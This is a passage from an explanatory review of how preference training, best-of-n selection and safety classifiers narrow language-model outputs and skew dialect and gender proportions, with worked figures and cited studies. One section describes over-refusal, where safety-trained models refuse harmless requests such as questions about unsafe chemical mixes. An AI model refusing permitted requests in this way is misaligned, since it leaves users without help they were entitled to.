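$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

Here s is the share of raters who prefer y. Solving for the gap gives

$$r(y)-r(y') = \log\frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If 60% of raters prefer y, the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The ideal solution under a KL penalty multiplies the odds between two outputs by the exponential of the gap divided by β, so

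$$\frac{p_\beta(y)}{p_\beta(y')} = \frac{p(y)}{p(y')}\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model is neutral, meaning that it gives both answers the same probability. The odds are then 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7 to 1, and the trained model gives the majority's answer 98.3% of the time. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Raters who prefer y | y's share at β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
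|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end of this range, even a 51/49 split in preferences produces a model that gives the majority's answer almost every time. The result also depends on how often the reference model gave each answer. If it gave the minority's answer nine times as often as the majority's, the majority's share in the 60/40 case at β = 0.1 would be 86% instead of 98%.

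Suppose raters split 60/40 between two answers, and a neutral model gives each answer half the time. A filter that accepts both answers leaves the model at 50/50. Best-of-n with the same reward model returns the majority's answer whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens 94% of the time with four samples and over 99.99% with 16. These rates don't depend on the size of the majority, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. Neither method reproduces the raters' 60/40 split.

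The exaggeration is harmful if raters disagree because they hold different values, since the model then suppresses a minority view. If 40% of the votes are careless mistakes, favouring the majority corrects them. A reward model trained only on the votes cannot distinguish these cases. For their chat experiments, Slocum and colleagues used a preference dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time. They note that much of this disagreement is probably random noise.

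### Giving entropy its own weight

A KL penalty combines two terms, cross-entropy and entropy. The cross-entropy term keeps outputs likely under the reference model, and the entropy term keeps them spread out. Slocum and colleagues' method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy a separate weight, α, and maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) + \alpha H(q) - \beta H(q,p), \qquad H(q,p) = -\sum_y q(y)\log p(y).$$

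Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. In the 60/40 case with a neutral reference model, the majority's odds become 1.5 to the power 1/α. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the majority's share from 98.3% to 88%, and at α = 1 the model matches the raters' 60%.

For general chat, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct with this method and with DPO, then drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They paired each of three diversity measures with each of three quality measures. On all nine pairings, a larger α gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the DPO model's sampling temperature. On six, it also beat sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens.

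The difference was visible in two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. The DPO model often used the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. At a temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more but contained many non-words. With α at twice β, the stories varied about as much and had far fewer non-words. Quality eventually fell as α rose, and Slocum and colleagues got the best results with α well below 1.

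The same tendency affected multiple-choice questions, where DPO made the model more overconfident. Raising α corrected this and kept accuracy similar. It also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model had many attempts, though ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium ones.

These comparisons change α but keep the preference data and the starting model the same, so they are good evidence that the weight on entropy in the training objective affects how much preference training narrows outputs. The 98% figure describes the ideal solution, which a real training run may not reach.

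### A preference for familiar text

Preference training could also narrow outputs when raters agree about quality, if they tend to favour familiar text. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a paper on measuring diversity, credits this idea, called typicality bias, to Zhang and colleagues, who developed the Verbalized Sampling prompts described in the previous section. The paper uses the idea to predict that a DPO-trained model will be less diverse than the fine-tuned model it started from.

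A short calculation shows how a slight bias could have a large effect. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality, u(y), plus a small bonus for being probable under the base model, a log p(y). Substituting this into the ideal solution gives

$$p_\beta(y) \propto p(y)^{1+a/\beta}\,e^{u(y)/\beta}.$$

If the base model writes one of two equally good opening lines twice as often as the other, the KL-regularised solution without the bonus for familiarity would keep the 2:1 ratio, as a filter would. With a = 0.05, the ratio would rise to 2.8:1 at β = 0.1 and to 64:1 at β = 0.01. Best-of-4 would return the more familiar line 99% of the time, however small the bonus.

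Verbalized Sampling, which prompts a model to list several responses, offers indirect evidence about how preference training affects less typical answers. According to Gurung and colleagues' summary of the original tests, it produced substantially more diverse answers than a direct request, at similar quality. The model could therefore still produce answers that a direct request rarely elicited. But this would be true whatever had made those answers rare, so the result does not establish that typicality bias was the cause.

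### Which stage of training loses the most?

Chat models usually go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, and often reinforcement learning with a verifier. Kirk and colleagues used a supervised model as their baseline, so their results leave out any diversity lost during supervised fine-tuning. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* examined each step in a controlled set-up and found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning have different effects on the diversity of next-token predictions and of whole outputs.

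Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the stages in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They compared three lines of 7-billion-parameter models that go back to one base model:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
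- **Instruct** started from Think's supervised model and went through the same three stages, with more varied data.
- **RL-Zero** skipped the first two stages and used reinforcement learning alone.

The table shows how much each stage changed embedding diversity, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

| | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
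|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest loss in both model lines that used it. DPO then removed only 4 points from Think, which had little diversity left. That was about 11% of what remained, compared with about 37% in Instruct. The effect of preference training therefore depends heavily on the model it starts from.

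Some of the diversity lost in supervised training may come from earlier selection. One of the two models that wrote Think's examples was DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, so Think may have inherited a distribution that reward training had already narrowed. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep drop to having only two teachers and recommend drawing examples from more sources. The comparison with Instruct fits this explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because Instruct's supervised stage started from a model that had already lost most of its diversity. That stage recovered a median of 40% of the loss.

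RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but this may not mean that reward training alone is almost harmless, because the RL-Zero models also gained little from it. Their single-attempt accuracy on school mathematics was between 50% and 61%, depending on the type of reward, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. The type of reward also affected diversity. Training on format instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, while training on code that had to pass tests kept 88%.

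### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

The 15 tasks include creative writing, where variety matters most. Karouzos and colleagues estimated the effective number of different stories among 16 responses to a prompt, from 1 if all had the same meaning to 16 if they were completely unrelated. The base model scored 6.9, and the final Think and Instruct models each scored about 2.6. A language model judge preferred the Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons with the base model.

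On the same task, Think's stories became more varied in wording but more similar in content. Its score for distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In Kirk and colleagues' PPO models, both kinds of diversity fell. The sampling temperature may explain part of this difference. Karouzos and colleagues set it to 0.6 for every model, although Olmo's developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. Base models tend to repeat phrases at low temperatures, which would lower the starting n-gram score.

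Think also lost 78% of the base model's embedding diversity on PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested values. Its answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Karouzos and colleagues cannot tell whether Think's contradictions reflect different viewpoints or incoherence, and their measures cannot identify which viewpoints disappeared.

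Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think loses diversity because it reasons before answering. Forcing the model to answer directly lowered accuracy by as much as 32% on some tasks but restored almost no diversity. Diversity recovered slightly on creative writing, from about 0.20 to 0.25 in embedding distance. They conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot solve the problem. Their experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it tested only this one change, and the results reported for Verbalized Sampling suggest that a different kind of prompt can help.

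### Counting only good outputs

Some of the lost diversity consists of mistakes, which a filter is meant to remove. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss among all outputs with the loss among correct ones. On a test of following format instructions, 83% of the loss remained when they counted only correct outputs. In mathematics the figure was 57–64%, and on two programming tests it was 38% and less than 10%. An ideal filter would have avoided this remaining loss.

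Open-ended text has no correct answers, but a quality score can play a similar role. Shypula and colleagues, whose measure of effective semantic diversity appeared in the first section, applied it to 100 creative writing prompts as well as to programs. A language model judge scored the quality V of each story between 0 and 1, and the similarity of pairs of stories. The diversity of a pair is

$$d(y,y') = V(y)\,V(y')\,\bigl(1-\text{similarity}(y,y')\bigr).$$

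The study compared base, supervised, DPO and reinforcement learning versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, always within the same family. The table gives the change from supervised fine-tuning as Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations. Values above 0.8 count as large. For stories, unweighted diversity is the judge's dissimilarity score before it is multiplied by quality. For programs, it is embedding distance, and quality means that the program runs without errors.

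| Compared with supervised fine-tuning | Unweighted diversity | Quality | Diversity including quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, DPO | −1.61 | +1.52 | +0.96 |
| Stories, reinforcement learning | −4.67 | +5.79 | +2.76 |
| Programs, DPO | −1.52 | +0.51 | +0.39 |
| Programs, reinforcement learning | −2.29 | +3.19 | +2.49 |

For stories, the ranking reverses on the same texts with the same judge. Preference-trained models wrote more similar stories, but under this formula their gain in quality outweighed the loss of diversity. DPO's gains in quality and combined diversity on programs were not statistically significant.

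Much of the reversal comes from the formula, which multiplies the qualities of both stories in a pair by their dissimilarity. Suppose a supervised model's stories each have a quality of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.2, while a preference-trained model's have a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6. The supervised model's pairs are twice as different, but its score is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 0.07, compared with 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 0.32, for the preference-trained model. Tripling the quality of both stories multiplies the score by nine, which outweighs halving their dissimilarity.

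Another complication is that the published version for programs counts a working program and a broken one as a different pair. A model that wrote a working program half the time and failed the other half would score about 0.5, even if all its working programs were identical.

When Shypula and colleagues compared only the programs that ran without errors, preference-trained models produced many more duplicates than supervised ones. The preference-trained models' advantage on the main measure therefore came from having more programs that ran without errors.

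Which model gives more variety depends on how many outputs the user can draw. Suppose 20% of model X's outputs succeed, spread evenly over 20 kinds of answer, and 90% of model Y's outputs succeed, spread evenly over 10 kinds.

| Outputs drawn | 32 | 69 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct good answers, model X | 5.5 | 10.0 | 19.2 |
| Distinct good answers, model Y | 9.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Shypula and colleagues drew 32 outputs per prompt, and reliability matters a great deal at that sample size. Preference training can increase useful variety for someone who reads a handful of responses, but someone who can generate hundreds and filter them automatically may do better with a model that has had less of it. The pass@k crossovers in mathematics follow the same pattern.

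For stories, the result also depends on the judge. Shypula and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to score both quality and similarity. If this model favours the same kinds of stories as preference training does, it will give low scores to unusual stories that some readers would enjoy, and losing those stories will count as an improvement.

### Similar answers from different models

All these studies measure variety within one model, but the evidence suggests that different models also give similar answers. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that the outputs of preference-trained models are very similar across many model families and sizes.

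Selecting for the same qualities would tend to have this effect. In the five-answer example, we can add a second model that gives A 10% of the time, B 25%, C 25%, D 30% and the harmful H 10%. If both models pass through the filter, which keeps the differences between them, they give the same type of answer 21% of the time. If both use best-of-16 with the same reward model, they both return B, the answer it scores highest, 98% of the time.

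Shared training data could produce the same similarity without any reward model. Many developers train on text from the same websites, and some train on the outputs of other developers' models, as Olmo's developers did with DeepSeek-R1. Comparing finished chat models therefore can't show how much of their similarity was caused by selection.

The effect may extend to what people write with these models. Padmakumar and He (2023), cited by Shypula and colleagues, found that essays written with help from an RLHF-trained model were less diverse than those written with help from a base model.

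### Separating selection from data and prompt format

Base models often receive plain text to continue, while chat models receive a template that marks the user's turn and the model's. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found that chat templates by themselves reduce diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* compares four stages of an earlier OLMo model, giving the base model raw prompts and the other three chat templates. A drop in diversity between the base and supervised models could therefore come from the template, the training examples or the training method. The later stages all use templates, so comparisons between them avoid this problem.

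Comparisons of released models have a similar weakness, because each training stage usually changes the data as well as the method. The Olmo stages and the model families that Shypula and colleagues studied both have this problem. RL-Zero allows a cleaner comparison in one respect, since it applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model, but it was trained mostly on checkable rewards and so provides little evidence about training on human preferences.

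Kirk and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of preference-based selection. Their PPO models started from the same supervised model that served as the baseline, and best-of-n changed no weights. PPO's loss of variety among summaries of a single post can therefore be attributed to reward training, though not to the reward alone, because training can also fall short of its ideal solution. Measuring the corresponding loss for best-of-n would require no new training. One could draw 256 summaries of a post from the supervised model, split them into 16 batches of 16, and compare the variety of the highest-reward summaries from each batch with that of 16 ordinary summaries of the same post.

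## Does removing harmful text leave the rest of the distribution intact?

An ideal filter removes only unacceptable text and keeps the rest in its original proportions. In practice, filters rely on classifiers, which flag some harmless text and miss some harmful text. Flagging harmless text distorts the distribution of what remains when the classifier rejects some kinds of harmless text more often than others. If it instead rejected a random fifth of all harmless outputs, the others would keep their proportions and the filter would only need more draws.

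Let a(y) be the probability that the classifier accepts output y. The filtered distribution is then

$$g_a(y) = \frac{p(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_{y'} p(y')\,a(y')},$$

so the filter multiplies the odds between two kinds of text by the ratio of their acceptance rates. Suppose that 10% of a model's acceptable text is in one dialect, and that the classifier wrongly rejects 20% of this text but only 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 acceptable texts, 80 of the 100 in the dialect pass, along with 882 of the other 900. The dialect's share falls from 10% to 80/962, or about 8.3%.

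A stricter threshold makes the loss worse. The table assumes that the classifier's scores for harmless text follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and that the dialect's average score is higher by just enough to produce the error rates above.

| Other text wrongly rejected | Dialect text wrongly rejected | Dialect's share of what passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 47% | 6.1% |
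| 25% | 70% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 89% | 2.4% |

Overall measures of diversity can easily miss such a change. When one group's share falls from 10% to 8.3%, the KL divergence between the old and new splits of the two groups is less than 0.002 nats. To find the loss, a researcher has to know which groups to look for and measure each one separately.

### Detoxification and dialect

Researchers first documented this problem in work on detoxification, which tries to stop language models from producing insults, slurs and threats. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token. Higher perplexity means the model predicts the text less well.

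One method, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal activations during generation to lower a toxicity classifier's score. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the paper calls White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". GeDi instead combines the model's probabilities with those of a second model trained on non-toxic text. Perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-Aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at GeDi's strongest tested setting.

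Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods relied on. Crowdworkers who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic. And because many abusive comments target minorities, a classifier can learn to treat the name of a minority group as a sign of abuse.

PPLM and GeDi steer the model instead of filtering its outputs, so their results are little evidence of how much a filter damages the rest of the distribution. The paper's "filtering" method is best-of-10, which returns the least toxic of ten continuations. The paper reports no perplexity for this method because the model's weights don't change. Crowdworkers compared the outputs of all four methods with those of the original model, using 50 prompts in each dialect. For every method, the outputs went off topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English.

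Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested filtering more directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They took C4, a large collection of web pages, removed the documents that scored above a threshold on Perspective API, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. Perspective API is a widely used classifier that estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic.

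| Highest score accepted | Documents kept | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 50.1% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 48.5% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 43.9% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 34.9% |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The mildest filter only slightly worsened the model's results on this test and on the least toxic text. The strictest filter discarded 78% of the documents, although only 0.6% of C4 has a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. It also reduced toxicity the most. With harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored as toxic fell from 44% to 17%.

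Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for text by or about some groups than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. The loss also rose more for text about ethnic minorities than for text about European Americans. The largest increase was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also raised the loss more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-Aligned English, which the model already predicted better.

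Welbl and colleagues also ran the classifier on the tweets themselves. It scored 27.9% of those in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in White-Aligned English. If the first group made up a tenth of a dataset, a filter with that threshold would reduce its share to about 8.7%, close to the worked example. Some of the tweets may really be abusive, so these percentages are not error rates. But human raters found the unfiltered model's continuations of the two groups of tweets about equally toxic, while the classifier scored continuations of the African-American English tweets higher, so some of the difference between the two percentages is probably classifier error.

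Filtering can also make the classifier's scores a less reliable measure of whether the filtering worked. Among continuations that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of those from the unfiltered model and 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered one. Human raters judged most of the high-scoring text from heavily detoxified models to be non-toxic. As real abuse becomes rare, false positives make up a growing share of what the classifier flags, so a developer who keeps lowering the score removes mainly harmless text.

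### Why a small increase in loss can hide a large omission

A filter can remove nearly all text about a group and still barely change the loss per token. Suppose that a filter accepts text about female actors only with a tiny probability ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that the loss per token on a document of n tokens rises by at most

$$-\frac{\log \varepsilon}{n}.$$

With ε at one in 100 million and a document of 100 tokens, the loss increases by at most 0.18 per token, because the penalty applies once per document and is averaged over all its tokens. The strictest training filter raised the loss on the least toxic documents by 0.17, and an increase of that size can accompany either a modest general decline or the near-total removal of a subject. A small difference in loss between groups therefore does not rule out bias, though a large one is good evidence of it.

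The same paper gives upper bounds on how much threshold filters and best-of-n would each raise the loss on sentences about six groups of people. For best-of-4, which returns the least toxic of four outputs, the bounds range from 0.09 to 0.13. For filters with thresholds between 0.05 and 0.2, they range from 0 to 0.05, but a threshold of 0.01 raises them to between 0.21 and 0.30. This fits the earlier calculations, in which a lenient filter changes the distribution less than best-of-4 and a very strict one changes it more. The bounds are looser for some procedures than for others, so they allow only a rough comparison.

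Neither detoxification study measured the diversity of generated text. Loss and perplexity on a group's writing measure mode coverage more directly than a general benchmark score does, because they show whether the model still gives that writing appreciable probability. But they don't show how often the model would produce such writing unprompted, or how varied its answers to one prompt would be.

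### The gender balance of DALL·E 2's images

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes a similar problem in an image generator. Before training DALL·E 2 on captioned images from the internet, OpenAI used classifiers to remove violent and sexual pictures. It chose thresholds that would catch nearly all of them, even if that meant removing harmless pictures too. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed pictures did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

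To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. When the prompt was "a ceo", the version trained on the full data produced more men than women, and the version trained on the filtered data produced almost only men. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

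In captions across the whole dataset, filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have made up 47.8% of their combined uses afterwards. This shift is small compared with the change in pictures of chief executives, so the average effect over a dataset can be much smaller than the effect on a particular prompt.

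OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. Dogs then make up a third of the remaining images, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. In the dialect example, counting each surviving dialect text 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, times would bring the share back to 10%.

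With hundreds of millions of images, OpenAI could not choose the weights by hand. It trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, and set the weight to

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.8 of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 4. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple because a more powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that filtering had made rarer.

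Reweighting shrank the first reduction in word frequency from 14% to about 1%, and turned the second, which had been 6%, into an increase of about 1%. On the prompts that had revealed the problem, the corrected model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. However, reweighting cannot bring back a kind of image that the filter removed completely. It also aims to restore the proportions in the original data, including any bias in them.

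For DALL·E 3, OpenAI made the filters less selective. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women. Both accounts measure how often certain subjects appear, which directly tests whether filtering preserves proportions, but only for the subjects OpenAI chose to count.

### Studies that found little cost

Other experiments have found that filtering does much less damage, though they looked for different kinds of damage. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained small models of 124 million parameters from scratch. They had three separate aims, which were to avoid toxic text, to avoid personal information such as email addresses, and to write Python code that follows a standard style guide. For each aim they compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives,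 three of which bear directly on filtering:

- **Filtering** discards documents whose average score is below a threshold and repeats the others to keep the amount of training the same.
- **Conditional training** keeps every document but puts a marker for "good" or "bad" before each sentence or line. At sampling time, the model continues from the "good" marker.
- **Reward-weighted regression** keeps every document and multiplies the loss on each sentence or line by exp(R/β), where R is its score.

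If the markers in conditional training applied to whole texts, filtering and conditional training would have the same target, the filtered distribution, but conditional training also lets the model learn from the bad text. Reward-weighted regression uses the same exponential weighting as the KL-regularised solution.

Korbak and colleagues measured diversity as the entropy of single words across 2,048 samples from each model. To detect repetition, they also measured the share of distinct words within each sample. On the toxicity and personal-information tasks, conditional training lowered the entropy compared with ordinary pretraining, and filtering also lowered it to some extent. Neither method caused a collapse in diversity, and both kept repetition close to its level under ordinary pretraining.

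Reward-weighted regression mostly kept the original entropy, with slightly more repetition, but it also did little to reduce toxicity. It probably preserved diversity because it barely changed the distribution. The weights may explain why the change was so small. In the toxicity runs, the score was minus the probability that a sentence was toxic, and β was 1, so a sentence that was certain to be toxic still counted exp(−1), or 37%, as much as a harmless one.

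Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted text on all three tasks. It also reduced general capability the most on two of them, personal information and code style, with capability measured as closeness to the output distribution of a much larger model. Yet on programming problems, filtering was the only one of the five methods to match ordinary pretraining at pass@100. This suggests that filtering for code style left the model's coverage of correct programs largely intact.

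These diversity results are reassuring only about vocabulary and repetition. Single-word entropy would hardly change if a dialect fell from 10% of the text to 8%, or if one viewpoint replaced another in similar words.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied filtering at sampling time in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). Their model continued fan fiction stories by one sentence. The program rejected any continuation that a classifier flagged as possibly introducing a physical injury and sampled again, up to 100 times.

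The final classifier used an extremely cautious threshold, rejecting anything that scored above 0.18%. In a test set of about 100,000 continuations, it missed only 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones. It also wrongly rejected 24.5% of the harmless ones, a higher rate than the dialect example assumes for its worst-affected group.

The classifier discarded a quarter of the harmless continuations, but this barely affected average quality. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to compare a filtered and an unfiltered continuation for each of 5,000 prompts. They preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss in quality.

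This experiment did not measure diversity. Each comparison used one continuation from each procedure, so a filter could remove every scene set in a hospital and still score 50% if the replacements were equally well written. The rejection rates suggest that the filter affected some stories more than others. It rejected about a quarter of randomly chosen continuations but 50–60% of those drawn during filtering, so the program needed roughly 2 to 2.5 draws per prompt. It would have needed about 1.3 if every prompt had the same acceptance rate. Some prompts must therefore have had much lower acceptance rates, and the filter could have changed the plot most in those stories.

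A researcher could easily check this by labelling the subject of each harmless continuation, such as a fight, an illness or a conversation, and comparing each subject's share before and after filtering. If the wrongly rejected quarter were a random sample, the shares would stay the same.

### Removing dangerous knowledge from pretraining data

Recent work uses filters to keep models from learning how to make weapons. Some loss of range is therefore intentional, but filtering may also remove knowledge of related subjects. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of models at Anthropic (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to random guessing, and they report that it preserved beneficial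 capabilities.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) applied the same idea to open-weight models. It used a stand-in for dangerous biological knowledge so that its data and results could be public. EleutherAI's blog post about the project describes a two-stage filter. The first stage searches for about 6,000 terms that are rare outside discussions of the subject and passes around 90% of documents. Any document with two or more of these terms goes to a classifier. Filtering more than 400 million documents this way added less than 1% to training compute.

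The filtered models did no better than chance at completing statements about the forbidden subject, and filtering had only a minor effect on general knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* found that circuit breaking, a method that alters a model's internal representations after pretraining, reduced general knowledge by a similarly small amount.

The two-stage design limits unequal rejection because it cannot wrongly reject a document that lacks the listed terms. False positives should therefore fall mainly on harmless text that uses the same vocabulary, such as writing on public health or the history of disease. A large loss in one small field would hardly change the average score on a test of general knowledge, because the test covers so many subjects.

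*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters medical text out of the training data and measures how well the model retains related subjects such as biology. The results suggest that models can learn a capability from short passages inside longer documents. Filtering individual tokens can remove these passages and keep the rest of each document, while filtering whole documents would have to discard a great deal of harmless text to catch them.

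These experiments report accuracy on knowledge tests, and the token-level study also measures how well the model predicts text. These results can show that a model still knows biology, but not whether it gives as many different explanations, stories or opinions as before.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training can have an effect similar to a filter's false positives. A model that learns to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about which household chemicals are unsafe to mix. This is called over-refusal.

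When a filter that draws again wrongly rejects an answer, it replaces it with another answer, while a model that over-refuses gives a refusal, which is nearly the same whatever the question. In the five-answer example, the filtered target has an entropy of 1.26 nats. If safety training made the model refuse that prompt 90% of the time and otherwise give the four acceptable answers in their old proportions, the entropy would be 0.45 nats. The variety among real answers would be unchanged, but a user would have to ask ten times on average to get one.

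In this case, a user could recover the original proportions by sampling repeatedly and discarding refusals. This would not work if the model always refused, or if it refused in place of some kinds of answers more often than others.

Researchers usually measure over-refusal as the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. This measures usefulness rather than diversity, though the two can overlap. If a model refuses 20% of harmless questions about one religion and 2% of those about others, the loss is calculated as in the dialect example, with prompts in place of outputs.

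Context can reduce such errors. Anthropic reports that a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons flagged some harmless discussions of current events. A second step reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic concludes that real conversations are often ambiguous in ways that synthetic test data do not capture well. A classifier's error rates in development may therefore underestimate how much harmless text it will reject in use.

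### Filtering outputs, fine-tuning data or pretraining data

Developers can apply the same classifier at three points, and its mistakes are much easier to correct at some points than at others.

| What the developer filters | What disappears | What the model can still produce | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs at sampling time | Flagged outputs | Everything it could before, once the filter is off | Switch off the filter |
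| Fine-tuning data | Flagged examples from the last stage of training | Much of what it learned in pretraining | Fine-tune again with different examples |
| Pretraining data | Flagged documents and any knowledge found only in them | What it learned from the accepted documents | Train on the missing text |

An output filter's errors are easy to correct, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter.

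Filtering the fine-tuning data gives the model acceptable examples to imitate but does not directly remove what it learned earlier. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training worked better when they used it throughout pretraining than when they introduced it later. On personal information, the average score for unwanted text was 0.0013 when they used the method throughout and 0.0018 when they used it only for the second half of training. The first model also took ten rounds of adversarial prompting to reach the failure rate that the second reached after one. Korbak and colleagues note that larger models forget their training data less readily, so fine-tuning may erase even less in a large model.

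Filtering the pretraining data can prevent a model from learning something in the first place. According to *Deep Ignorance*, safety measures added after pretraining have rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning by someone trying to remove them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which undoing a pretraining filter took orders of magnitude more computation. Whether this also holds for biological models is an open question. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, relied on such a filter, excluding the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants.

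The same durability is a disadvantage when the filter removes text it should have kept. OpenAI justified its broad filters for DALL·E 2 by arguing that a developer can always teach a model more later, while making it forget is much harder. That argument works for a missing subject that someone notices and has data for, but less well for a dialect that has become slightly rarer in every kind of document. There is no single gap to notice, and fine-tuning on a small sample of the dialect would not restore the range of subjects it once covered.

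Errors can also compound when a developer filters at several points, as happens over rounds of self-training. Suppose a developer filters the pretraining data and later the model's outputs, using two classifiers that each reject 20% of harmless text in the dialect and 2% of other harmless text. If their errors are independent and the model reproduces the proportions in its training data, the dialect's share of harmless text falls from 10% to 8.3% after the first filter and to 6.9% after the second. If the two classifiers make the same mistakes, the second filter doesn't reduce the share further, because the first has already removed the text it would wrongly reject.

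## Which changes to selection or reward preserve diversity?

An exact filter doesn't change the relative probabilities of the acceptable answers, so developers who want better answers or a wider range of them have to change selection or training. They can change which examples the model learns from, what the reward measures, or what training maximises.

### Choosing rarer examples

In its usual form, DPO trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in a batch. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, keep DPO's loss and change only the pairs. Their method, DivPO, works as follows for each prompt:

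1. The model writes N responses, and a reward model scores them.
2. Responses that score close to the best one form a "chosen" pool, and those that score close to the worst form a "rejected" pool. The setting ρ defines "close" as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst scores.
3. Training prefers the most unusual response in the chosen pool to the most typical one in the rejected pool.

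A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool, or if a language model rates it as unusual.

In the five-answer example, scores run from 0 to 0.9. With ρ at 35%, any answer scoring above 0.585 enters the chosen pool, so A, B, C and D qualify, and D, the rarest, becomes the preferred answer in training. With ρ at 10%, only B qualifies. With ρ at 0, the method is ordinary DPO.

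DivPO therefore filters the answers and then picks the rarest one in the chosen pool. A neutral filter would pick at random from that pool, and best-of-n would pick the answer with the highest reward. If the pairs come from the current model throughout training (the online version), DivPO stops favouring D once training has made it common enough that it is no longer the rarest answer. Best-of-n would keep picking B, because B has the highest reward however common it becomes.

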